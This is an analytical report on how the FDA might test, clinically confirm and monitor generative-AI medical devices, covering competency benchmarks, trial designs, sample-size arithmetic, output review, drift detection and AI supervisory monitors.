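### Comments on "competency"

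The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous testing but objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to evaluate performance, reliability, limitations and safety under defined conditions of use, without "broad claims of generalized 'competency'". The sponsor would name the clinical tasks its device must perform safely, such as gathering information, identifying suitable treatments or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Testing would then establish where the device is and isn't reliable, what remains uncertain and which safeguards it needs. The Chamber argues this approach would avoid implying that the device has human-like ability.

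The Chamber has a good point about the word. If a company could advertise that its device had passed a competency exam, patients might trust it with questions nobody had tested it on. A statement that the device recognized 300 of 300 simulated emergencies is harder to misread. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are separately worried about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

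The two methods have much in common despite the argument over the name. Like the Chamber, the FDA would fit the tests to the device's intended use, and most of the Chamber's tasks match one of the ten elements. The methods differ most for broad conversational devices. A list of tasks covers what the sponsor expects the device to do, but users will ask for other things. The Chamber's sample tasks don't include staying in scope or performing equally well for different groups of people. Both abilities matter in every task. A device could do well on each listed task and still give opioid doses to anyone who claimed to be a nurse. The FDA could drop the word "competency" and still test for both abilities.

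The Chamber also wants the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know how their products fail, so their help would probably improve the tests. But their own devices would have to pass those tests, which is a reason to have someone else choose the final questions and keep them secret.

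## Confirming performance in clinical conditions

A benchmark doesn't test a device with its intended users or in the setting where they will use it, so the FDA is considering a second stage, clinical confirmation, under real or realistic conditions.

### What happens when people use a chatbot

The best evidence for a second stage comes from an experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public did far worse with a chatbot than the chatbot did alone. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, in which most people searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group supplied 600 answers.

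The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so 34.5% of the time or less. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged across the three models, so more than half of the drop happened after the chatbot had mentioned one. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group, while the models alone did so 56.3% of the time.

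The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and participants were little better than chance at choosing among them.

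Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. That is a serious problem for the FDA's idea of testing with virtual patients, at least if sponsors use them to predict how the public will fare.

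All three chatbots date from 2024. Newer models would probably be better at recommending a course of action, which these did poorly even without users. But more medical knowledge could add only about five points to the 94.9%. To close the rest of the gap, a chatbot would have to ask for the missing symptoms and make its main recommendation hard to overlook. Newer models may be better at both. All five models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested sent the patient with ketoacidosis to emergency care, but the researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves. Only another experiment, with newer models and real users, could show how much of the gap remains.

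### The five approaches

The FDA is considering five ways to confirm performance, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients.

The first is retrospective evaluation, in which the sponsor runs the device on past records of real patients. Where real data is scarce, the sponsor could add synthetic cases. Retrospective evaluation shows how the device handles contradictory notes and missing laboratory results, and the sponsor can sometimes check the device's answers against what happened next. If a patient went home with "indigestion" and came back with a heart attack, the right answer is clear. The method is fast and puts nobody at risk. But a medical record contains only what a clinician thought to ask about and write down. If a doctor has already recorded that the pain spreads to the jaw, the device gets credit for recognizing a heart attack without having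 to ask about the jaw.

In shadow deployment, the device runs during live care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The sponsor can find practical faults this way, such as a sepsis warning that arrives an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics, or a laboratory feed that drops potassium results. The sponsor can also see how the device performs on current patients at a particular hospital, but does not learn whether doctors would accept wrong suggestions or ignore correct ones.

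Shadow deployment is also a poor fit for a chatbot that talks to patients, because a hidden chatbot can't hold a conversation. It could listen to calls to a nurse helpline and record what it would have asked next, but the caller would answer the nurse's question instead. After one or two exchanges, the sponsor would be testing the device on a conversation the nurse had led.

Standardized patient interactions fill that gap. Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams, so the sponsor can see which questions the device asks and what it does with the answers. Google researchers used this method to test AMIE, a conversational system for diagnosis. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes a randomized comparison in which actors consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, across 159 scenarios. Specialist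 doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The format probably favored AMIE, since few doctors are used to diagnosing strangers by text chat.

Actors are also easier to talk to than patients, because they know their symptoms and answer the question put to them. More than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read began with important details missing. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a chatbot with a diverse range of ordinary users before releasing it to the public. None of the FDA's five approaches quite covers such testing. Standardized patient interactions come closest, and the FDA could extend them to untrained people who must decide for themselves what to say and whether to follow the advice.

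In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's output on real cases, either knowing its source or "blinded" to it. This is most useful when there is no single right answer, such as for a treatment plan that is reasonable but omits a follow-up scan. Blinding helps prevent graders from marking the device down for being a machine, though they may still recognize its style or give too much credit for fluent writing. Like retrospective tests, grading based only on written cases can't show what the patient would have said if asked.

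The sponsor plans a prospective study in advance, then follows new patients as they receive care. Some of these studies are randomized trials. Of the five approaches, only a prospective study can show whether patients end up better off with the device than without it. But it is slow and expensive, and it can still miss rare harms.

The order is therefore only a rough guide. Adjudication ranks above standardized patients, but a sponsor could have doctors grade thousands of outputs without learning whether the device asks good questions. Sponsors can also combine the methods, as a study in Kenya shows.

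### Trials in real care

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. For those without it, the software ran unseen, as in a shadow deployment. Independent doctors then graded a random sample of 5,666 visits.

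Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. With practice, the share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group. Penda had coached clinicians to use the tool and tracked their use of it, so a clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller benefit.

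The graders worked from the clinicians' notes, and software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The study found no significant difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, helped run the study. As a follow-up, the nonprofit PATH set up a randomized trial of AI Consult to measure patients' outcomes directly. Outcomes matter to the FDA because fewer errors in the notes are worth much less if patients recover no faster.

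*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that treats patients directly, and measured patients' symptoms rather than the quality of notes. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. At the eight-week follow-up, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users who had depression, clearly more than on the waiting list. But people on the waiting list got no attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something to talk to. Staff also monitored the conversations, which a company might not do after launch. And with only 106 people using the chatbot, a serious harm that affects one user in 1,000 would have had about a 10% chance of appearing in the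 trial.

### Choosing an approach

The FDA says clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." In Question 11, according to Arnold & Porter, it asks how sponsors should choose and justify an approach. Innolitics expects a device's position on the risk chart to determine how far up the list of approaches its sponsor must go, but Covington notes that the FDA's paper sets no requirements for any part of the chart.

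A device's risk is useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for, but much less useful for deciding what kind. To choose the kind, a sponsor would do better to identify the failures its benchmark could not have revealed and then choose the cheapest method that could reveal them.

For software that drafts chest X-ray reports for radiologists, testing on old scans from several hospitals would reveal most of its errors, and shadow deployment would show whether it works with each hospital's equipment. The main remaining question is whether radiologists correct its mistakes. The sponsor could answer that without involving patients by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the radiologists catch.

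Old records and shadow deployment would reveal little about a chatbot that tells people whether their chest pain needs an ambulance, because the danger lies in what people leave out and whether they follow the advice. Its sponsor should probably start by testing it with actors and ordinary users. The sponsor could then run a prospective study in which nurses call each person back within minutes, to measure bad advice before it does much harm. A prospective study is harder to avoid for software that prescribes antibiotics by itself, because no earlier test includes the consequences of its acting alone.

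In its comments on the evaluation questions, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence of performance, workflow fit and risk to support a review. Such examples would be useful because shadow deployment costs much less than a trial, so companies will want to rely on it. The FDA could reasonably use the X-ray software as an example where shadow deployment could provide much of the evidence, and the chest pain chatbot as an example where it couldn't. The Chamber also wants sponsors to test whether a device responds properly as new information emerges, which shadow deployment can't do in a conversation.

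### Which clinicians to compare with

All of these methods need a standard of comparison. The FDA suggests two for open-ended answers, a panel of qualified clinicians and a median clinician in practice, and they serve different purposes.

A panel decides the right answers, and the median clinician's score measures how often a typical doctor reaches them. Suppose a panel settles the answers to 100 cases and the median clinician agrees with it on 88. A device that agrees with the panel on 90 would pass if it had to score at least as well as the median clinician, but would fail if it had to agree with the panel 95% of the time. A sponsor that wants to use the median clinician as its benchmark still needs a panel, or some other source of right answers, to grade both the device and the clinicians.

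Panels make mistakes too. If three experts are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority verdict will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Judged against that verdict, a perfect device would appear to be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a device that was actually wrong 5% of the time would appear to be wrong 7.5% of the time. Experts trained in the same way tend to share mistakes, so the panel's error rate could be higher than 2.8%.

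When a device is compared with clinicians, the choice of clinicians can affect the result as much as the choice of device. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a simulated psychiatric hospital in which 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts interviewed patients. On five objective measures of competence, the strongest model built for medicine trailed the trainees by an average of 27 percentage points and the experts by 37. Yet the best models scored higher than the experts on ratings of how appropriate the treatment was (3.48 against 2.96). A sponsor that could choose both the clinicians and the measure could make the same kind of product look dangerous or excellent. According to DHInsights, the FDA recognizes part of this problem, since it asks whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists.

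The FDA also suggests that the right comparison may involve a clinician and device working together, if that is how people will use the product. Their joint performance is hard to predict from how either does alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. By contrast, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

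The students probably succeeded where the British public failed because they knew which findings to report and could recognize a plausible diagnosis. Evidence from trained users should therefore carry little weight if the sponsor plans to sell the device to patients.

A clinician may also be the wrong comparator for devices that patients use themselves. Someone who consults a chatbot at two in the morning is usually choosing between it and a search engine. A device that performs worse than a median doctor could still help that person, but the sponsor would have to show that it works better than what people already do. The three chatbots in the Oxford-led experiment did not.

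### How many cases

Question 12 is about endpoints and sample sizes. Lenz considers the five approaches reasonable and sees precedents for them among other types of device, but expects the statistics to be the difficult part. The FDA concedes that such studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints".

The simplest aim is to estimate an error rate. If a sponsor expects a rate *p* and wants to know it to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

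cases = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 cases.

Showing that a device is no worse than clinicians takes many more. No study can prove that two error rates are identical, so the sponsor picks a margin and tries to rule out a difference larger than that, which statisticians call showing non-inferiority. If both really have an error rate of *p*, the number needed is

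cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 means that a device worse than the clinicians by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is the chance that a device as good as the clinicians would pass. With a 5% error rate and a 2-point margin, the study needs about 1,860 cases for the device and another 1,860 for the clinicians.

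The design of the study can change these numbers a great deal:

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 points | 456 |
| Non-inferiority at a 5% error rate, 2-point margin | 1,860 per group |
| The same, but with a 1-point margin | 7,450 per group |
| The same 2-point margin, with the device and clinicians judging the same cases and sharing half their errors | 980 in total |
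| The same 2-point margin in a trial that randomizes doctors with 50 patients each, if 2% of the variation in errors is between doctors | 3,690 per group |
| Non-inferiority for severe errors at a rate of 0.5%, with a 0.2-point margin | 19,500 per group |

Testing the device and the clinicians on the same cases reduces the number of patients needed the most, and it can be done with old records or a shadow deployment. A trial that changes patients' care usually can't do this, because each patient gets only one version of the care. Trials that randomize doctors also need extra patients, because a careless doctor tends to make the same errors with different patients.

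A 2-point margin is loose when clinicians have a 5% error rate, because it would allow a device an error rate of up to 7%, which is 40% higher. A service handling 100,000 conversations a day could then make 2,000 more errors daily than clinicians would. The margin should depend on how much harm the errors do, and severe errors need a separate and much smaller one. As the last row shows, few sponsors could afford to test that smaller margin in a trial before launch.

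Innolitics proposes to reduce the cost by having an AI judge measure the error rate while human experts check a subsample. This requires more cases, so it could work where cases are plentiful and grading is the main expense. If the judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, the number of cases needed per group rises from 1,860 to about 4,560, because the false alarms partly hide any real difference. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both groups, but a language model may be more lenient toward text that resembles its own than toward a doctor's hurried notes. A larger sample wouldn't correct that bias, so the experts' subsample would have to include enough answers from both the device and the doctors to measure the judge's accuracy on each.

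## Monitoring a device in use

Even a large study before launch covers only patients at that time and, usually, one version of the device. In its discussion paper, the FDA is considering three ways to keep checking a device after launch: repeating the benchmark, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift, a change in performance that can happen with or without a deliberate update. In Question 20, it also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. Whether monitoring could justify less evidence before launch depends heavily on how quickly these methods find a problem.

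### Repeating the benchmark

In periodic re-benchmarking, the sponsor repeats the device's premarket tests and compares the results with the original pass marks. This requires the test cases, scoring rubrics and earlier results, but no new patient data. Because the test cases stay the same, a lower score points to a change in the device rather than in its users. If a triage device recognized 294 of 300 emergencies in January but only 270 in June, something in the device has changed. Re-benchmarking is therefore well suited to catching an unannounced change to the foundation model by its developer.

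Innolitics suggested in 2024 that sponsors test their devices every night. An AI model would write synthetic cases resembling those at each hospital, software would work out the right answers, and the system would compare them with the device's answers. Testing this often requires a strict threshold for the alarm. If chance variation set it off on 2% of nights, there would be about seven false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

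Rerunning the same benchmark won't detect changes outside the device. For example, a device that recommends antibiotics based on outdated local resistance patterns will keep getting full marks if the answer key is equally outdated. Scores on a public test could also rise because its cases got into the model's training data, without any improvement in the clinic. Running the test costs little, but paying doctors to write new cases, update the answer key and grade the answers that software can't costs more.

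### Reviewing real outputs

Clinicians who review real outputs can find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as patients asking a wound-care assistant about painkillers. They need the whole conversation, any documents the device retrieved, and permission to read both. But they can't see what the patient left out, or what happened next. Advice to rest a sore back looks sensible unless the reviewer knows the patient went into hospital the next day with a spinal infection. To find out, the sponsor could call some users or link the conversations to medical records, at extra cost.

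Review also takes a lot of the reviewers' time. At six minutes per output, grading 200 outputs a month would take 20 hours, or 40 if two clinicians graded each one.

Suppose 2% of a device's outputs contain a harmful error, and the rate then doubles to 4%. Among 200 outputs, the reviewers should find about four errors a month before the change and eight after it. Because the monthly count varies by chance, the sponsor has to choose a number that will set off an alarm. The chance of finding exactly *k* errors among *n* outputs, when the true rate is *p*, is

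C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from *n*. Adding up the chances for nine errors or more gives 2.0% at the old rate and 41% at the new one. An alarm set at nine would therefore sound falsely about once in four years, and would take about two and a half months on average to catch the doubling. There is a 21% chance that it would stay silent for three months. If the device produces 10,000 outputs a month, the change adds 200 harmful errors each month, or about 490 by the time the alarm sounds in an average case.

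Setting the alarm at eight errors would raise the monthly chance of catching the change to 55%, but it would also produce a false alarm about one month in 20. A larger sample improves detection without that penalty:

| Outputs reviewed per month | Errors that set off the alarm | False alarms, share of months | Chance of catching the doubling each month | Average months to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
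| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 14% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 9 | 2.0% | 41% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 15 | 1.6% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% | 96% | 1.0 |

The sponsor can also learn more from 200 outputs a month by combining the results across months. If the alarm is set at nine errors a month, three consecutive months with eight errors each would not trigger it. But if the sponsor expected 12 errors in those 600 outputs, 24 or more would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. For this reason, factories have long used control charts that carry each period's excess forward.

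These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If a careful expert panel established the 2% error rate before launch and the monthly reviewers notice only 70% of errors, the alarm at nine errors would catch a doubling of the rate in 11% of months, and detection would take nine months on average. The sponsor should therefore measure the starting rate with the same kind of reviewers as in the monthly checks, working at the same speed.

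Random sampling is a poor way to monitor rare, severe errors. If severe errors doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of outputs, the reviewers would find none in two months out of three. An alarm triggered by a single severe error would also go off in 18% of months when the error rate had not changed. A sponsor could instead have clinicians read every conversation that mentions, say, chest pain or an overdose. That would find more of the dangerous errors but would not give an error rate for the whole device.

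### Watching for drift

Software can look for drift by tracking simple statistics on all of the device's inputs and outputs. For example, the share of messages in Spanish might rise from 5% to 20%, or the share of people with chest pain whom the device sends to the emergency department might fall from 60% to 45%. Nobody has to grade the answers, so once the sponsor has the logs, this takes little work and can detect a change within days.

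Neither of those changes proves that the device is getting worse. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients may have signed up, or an advertisement may have attracted younger users who mostly have strained muscles. And a device that has missed ketoacidosis since its first day will show no drift. An alert is therefore best treated as a reason for clinicians to investigate. When the FDA asked about real-world performance in September 2025, Crowell & Moring gave the example of an imaging software maker that could pair automatic alerts for changes in the data with periodic review by radiologists.

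The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), an answer to the same request, suggests recording when a device's patients start to differ from its training data. A sponsor that can't see the foundation model's training data could instead compare current users with the people and cases in its premarket tests.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, told the FDA that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may carry lower risk and may not require postmarket monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. Locking a model removes one source of drift, but patients, guidelines and bacteria can still change. A sponsor that rents its model from another company also may not control whether the model changes.

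### Software that supervises the device

A supervisory agent would be a second AI system that reads the device's conversations and flags possible errors. It could read all 10,000 outputs a month instead of 200, so it would be much more likely to come across a rare failure. It would need access to every conversation, and its running cost would grow with use, but it would probably still be far cheaper than paying doctors to read them all.

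Hall Render reports that the FDA recognizes these tools would need evaluation too. A supervisor can be good at detecting a change in the error rate even if it's a poor guide to the true rate. The AI judge from the benchmarking example, which catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, flagged 670 of 10,000 outputs when only 200 were harmful. It would flag 840 if the number of harmful outputs doubled to 400. Chance usually moves the total by only about 25, so the sponsor would notice the rise in the first month.

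That works only while the supervisor's own accuracy stays the same. Suppose an update to a foundation model that both systems use doubles the device's error rate and cuts the share of errors the supervisor catches from 90% to 50%. The supervisor now flags 680 outputs instead of 670, so the sponsor sees almost no change. If instead the supervisor starts wrongly flagging 7% of good answers while the device doesn't change, it will flag 866 outputs, and the sponsor may look for a device fault that doesn't exist.

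A sponsor therefore has to test the supervisor before relying on it and keep testing it afterwards. One way is to mix outputs with known errors into those the supervisor reads. With 200 planted errors, the sponsor could measure the share the supervisor catches to within about four percentage points. It would also help to build the supervisor on a different foundation model from the device's and to update the two at different times.

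Innolitics has proposed having a second AI model check the first. People would still be needed, since the two models may make the same mistakes. The second model would mainly help a sponsor make better use of its clinicians' time.

If the supervisor can instead block an answer before the user sees it, it is effectively part of the device. At the same 5% rate of false flags, it would withhold 490 of the 9,800 good answers in a month, some of them perhaps urgent. The sponsor would therefore have to test the two systems together.

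### Adverse event reports

Most of this monitoring would be new. The FDA now depends largely on reports that manufacturers and hospitals must file, which it collects in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Doctors' offices and patients don't have to report anything.

The reports already contain little useful detail about older kinds of AI. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have been involved in 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell.

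*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analyzed 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved a problem with how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. That is worrying for chatbots, because so much depends on what people leave out and which advice they follow. Both studies are about devices such as scanners and imaging software, and neither could show how many errors went unreported. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't record how often people used each device without trouble.

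The American Hospital Association says the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details on risks specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for changes in the patient population. These fields would help with reports like the 148 in which Handley and colleagues found too little information, but they wouldn't help with events that nobody reports.

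Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her swollen calf and it answers that she probably has a strain. Four days later a hospital treats her for a blood clot in her lung, and her hospital record will probably mention the clot but not the chatbot. The case will be reported only if she or her doctor realizes that the advice was wrong, connects it with the delay, knows that the chatbot is a medical device, and takes the trouble to tell someone. If each of these four steps happened a third of the time, about 1 case in 80 would reach the manufacturer.

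People may not know that AI was involved. The patient advocate Grace Cordovano told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that patients "have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care", MedTech Dive reported. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI is used in decisions or communications about their care.

When nobody is badly hurt, the duty to report depends on whether the device malfunctioned. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a chatbot's specification allows 2% of answers to be wrong, a sponsor could argue that one wrong answer is within specification and so is not a malfunction. Lenz's complaint about design inputs therefore matters for reporting as well as testing.

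Some harms are also too small for the present system to capture. Andrea Downing, president of the patient group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience an AI device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests, confusion or distress. She said these rarely appear in traditional reporting metrics, according to MedTech Dive. In 2024, the FDA's advisers called for a central database, similar to the existing one, where users could report errors made by generative AI, according to RAPS. A button beside each answer would make reporting much easier, but users could still report only the errors they notice, and they usually don't notice a convincing hallucination.

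### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies should divide the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter. CTA, the trade group for consumer technology companies, wrote to the agency that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools in health care, or how.

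Provider groups responded in October 2026 that developers should be accountable, Vaidya reports. The American Hospital Association was among those that responded to the FDA's 2026 paper, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In a December 2025 letter on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, the association had already argued that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It explained that hospitals assess the AI they use but have trouble finding flaws in a system whose workings they can't see. The association wants the FDA to set standards for vendors that cover performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users. Depending on a device's class, vendors might revalidate it periodically or monitor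 it continuously. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do this work.

Manufacturers accept that they have duties after a device is sold but say the existing ones are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* collects their answers to the 2025 request. MDMA points out that the quality rules already require every manufacturer to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says manufacturers already study device logs as well as complaints. AdvaMed told the FDA that no single approach to performance monitoring suits every AI device.

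AdvaMed is right about that last point, since software that outlines tumors doesn't need the same monitoring as a chatbot that advises on chest pain. But the quality rules that MDMA lists don't specify how many outputs to review or how large a rise in errors should prompt action. A sponsor with an excellent system for handling complaints could still receive almost none about hallucinations. RAPS notes that complaint handling and feedback are among the top problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the quality regulation that took effect in 2026. This weakens the claim that existing procedures are reliable enough, although the inspections cover all kinds of devices and don't show that AI companies do badly.

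Pooling data from many hospitals makes a rise in errors easier to detect, which supports the providers' position. A hospital that reviews 50 outputs a month has a 14% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled. If 20 hospitals each contribute 50 outputs to one pool, the chance rises to 96%. Only the sponsor, or somebody working with it, is likely to be able to combine data from all of its customers.

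Pooling data can also hide a local problem. If the error rate doubles at just one of the 20 hospitals, perhaps because a new laboratory system reports potassium in a different format, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. The hospital is more likely than the sponsor to know about the new system. It would therefore be sensible for the sponsor to run and pay for the monitoring, and for hospitals to report changes in their equipment and patients, along with the errors they see.

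Sponsors also have a reason not to search thoroughly for errors, because finding them can lead to recalls and lawsuits. The reviewers should therefore be independent, as in benchmarking, and the sponsor should set the sampling method and the alarm threshold in advance. Patients who answered the 2025 request also wanted more information. Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist with a chronic condition, asked that companies tell patients how AI is involved in their care and when a model has been updated.

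Small hospitals would struggle most if hospitals had to do the monitoring. Reviewing 50 outputs a month from each of ten products would take about 50 hours. The American Hospital Association says that some rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that this has kept many of them from deploying AI tools. It asks federal agencies to provide training, technical help and possibly grants. Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, warns that monitoring won't be widely implemented if it costs too much or burdens staff. It would start by leaving out AI devices that are predictable or pose little risk.

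However, the hospital association's letter is weaker where it asks the FDA to clarify that monitoring standards wouldn't apply to clinical decision support or administrative tools. Much of that software isn't a device, so the FDA has little power over it. But excluding it would leave hospitals to monitor those tools themselves or negotiate contracts that require vendors to do it, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power.

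### Access to patients' conversations

All of these methods except repeating the benchmark use patients' data. When a hospital supplies the data, the hospital and the sponsor must address consent, licensing, state privacy laws and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Crowell & Moring advises them to check that consent forms clearly cover later uses of the data, including device monitoring, and to secure the data while sending it. HIPAA lets hospitals share some information with manufacturers for safety monitoring without each patient's authorization, but hospitals may still hesitate to send whole conversations to a technology company.

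Conversations are also much harder to make anonymous than laboratory results. A patient might write, "I teach third grade in Harlan and I've been dizzy since my husband's funeral on Friday." Removing the job, the town and the funeral would protect her identity, but a reviewer might need to know about the funeral to judge whether the device should have asked about grief, sleep or new medication. Reviewers could instead read conversations inside the hospital's system and send the sponsor only their grades. That protects patients better, but it requires staff and secure access at every site, which small hospitals may lack.

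## Accepting less evidence before marketing in exchange for monitoring

If a sponsor can detect a failing device quickly, the FDA might not need to know as much about it before it goes on sale. According to a sentence Innolitics quotes from the discussion paper, the agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty regarding a GenAI-enabled device's benefit-risk profile" by relying more on postmarket monitoring. The FDA asks the public about this tradeoff in Question 18.

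Suppose a skin-care chatbot makes no severe errors in 300 test cases. Its true rate of severe errors could still be nearly 1%. The FDA could ask for 3,000 cases before launch, or it could let the sponsor start selling the chatbot now and collect the other 2,700 cases from real users. The sponsor might end up with the same number of cases either way, but the second plan uses customers as test subjects.

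According to Arnold & Porter, the device would also be re-evaluated, and changes to it would be controlled. Covington thinks the FDA may be open to doing some checks after launch instead of before, but sees no sign that it wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The sponsor would presumably still have to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the disagreement is about how much doubt can remain under that standard.

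### The case for the trade

Innolitics argues that monitoring covers the device version in use and its actual patients, whereas a premarket study covers a version the sponsor froze months before launch.

Some failures are also too rare for a premarket study to find. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a study of 2,000 conversations has an 18% chance of including at least one. A service that holds 100,000 conversations a month will produce about ten dangerous answers in that time, although somebody still has to notice them. The FDA may only be able to learn about the rarest errors after launch.

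The sponsor also has to pay for a premarket study before it has any revenue, and Innolitics says this can bankrupt a company. The cost of monitoring comes later and grows with sales. A long study can hurt patients too. If a mental health chatbot works, people in a county with no psychiatrist go without it while the trial runs.

Innolitics goes further and claims the FDA would end up with more evidence. But it also says any serious manufacturer will monitor its device after launch regardless. If so, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring that would happen anyway. The trade produces more evidence only if manufacturers monitor more thoroughly than they otherwise would, or if they have to give the FDA results they would have kept to themselves.

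Some of the industry has resisted that kind of duty. When the FDA asked about real-world performance in 2025, AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could undermine both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed was commenting on AI devices in general, not on accepting less evidence before marketing. Still, a company can't reasonably ask for a smaller study because it will monitor its device closely and then object to rules for that monitoring.

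### The case against

Patients would bear the extra uncertainty, and most wouldn't know it, because someone who downloads an authorized device will probably assume that the FDA has settled whether it works. Participants in a clinical trial, by contrast, normally sign a consent form that explains what the researchers don't yet know, and an ethics board has reviewed the plan.

Less evidence before launch can also make monitoring worse, because the premarket results are the baseline for later comparisons. If a sponsor finds two harmful errors in 100 test cases, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 7%. If monitoring later found a rate of 4%, the sponsor could hardly tell whether the device had deteriorated. With 40 errors in 2,000 cases, the range is about 1.4% to 2.7%, and a rate of 4% would be a clear sign of deterioration. The FDA could avoid relying on a baseline by setting an absolute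 limit, such as 3%, but it would need some reason to think the device met that limit at launch.

The sponsor then has to act on a warning. In the monitoring example, where a device produced 200 extra harmful errors a month, reviewers took about two and a half months on average to notice. Another 600 errors would occur if the sponsor needed three more months to agree on the cause and fix the problem, compared with about seven if it could switch the function off within a day.

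Software is easier to withdraw than a hip implant, because a sponsor can disable a chatbot everywhere in minutes, while a surgeon has to remove each implant. But people may have come to depend on the software. A clinic that has cut its nurse helpline can't rebuild it quickly, and a patient who has adjusted his insulin with an app for a year still needs a dose the night the app is disabled. The sponsor also loses revenue when it switches the device off, so it has a reason to wait for more data.

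### How earlier trades have worked

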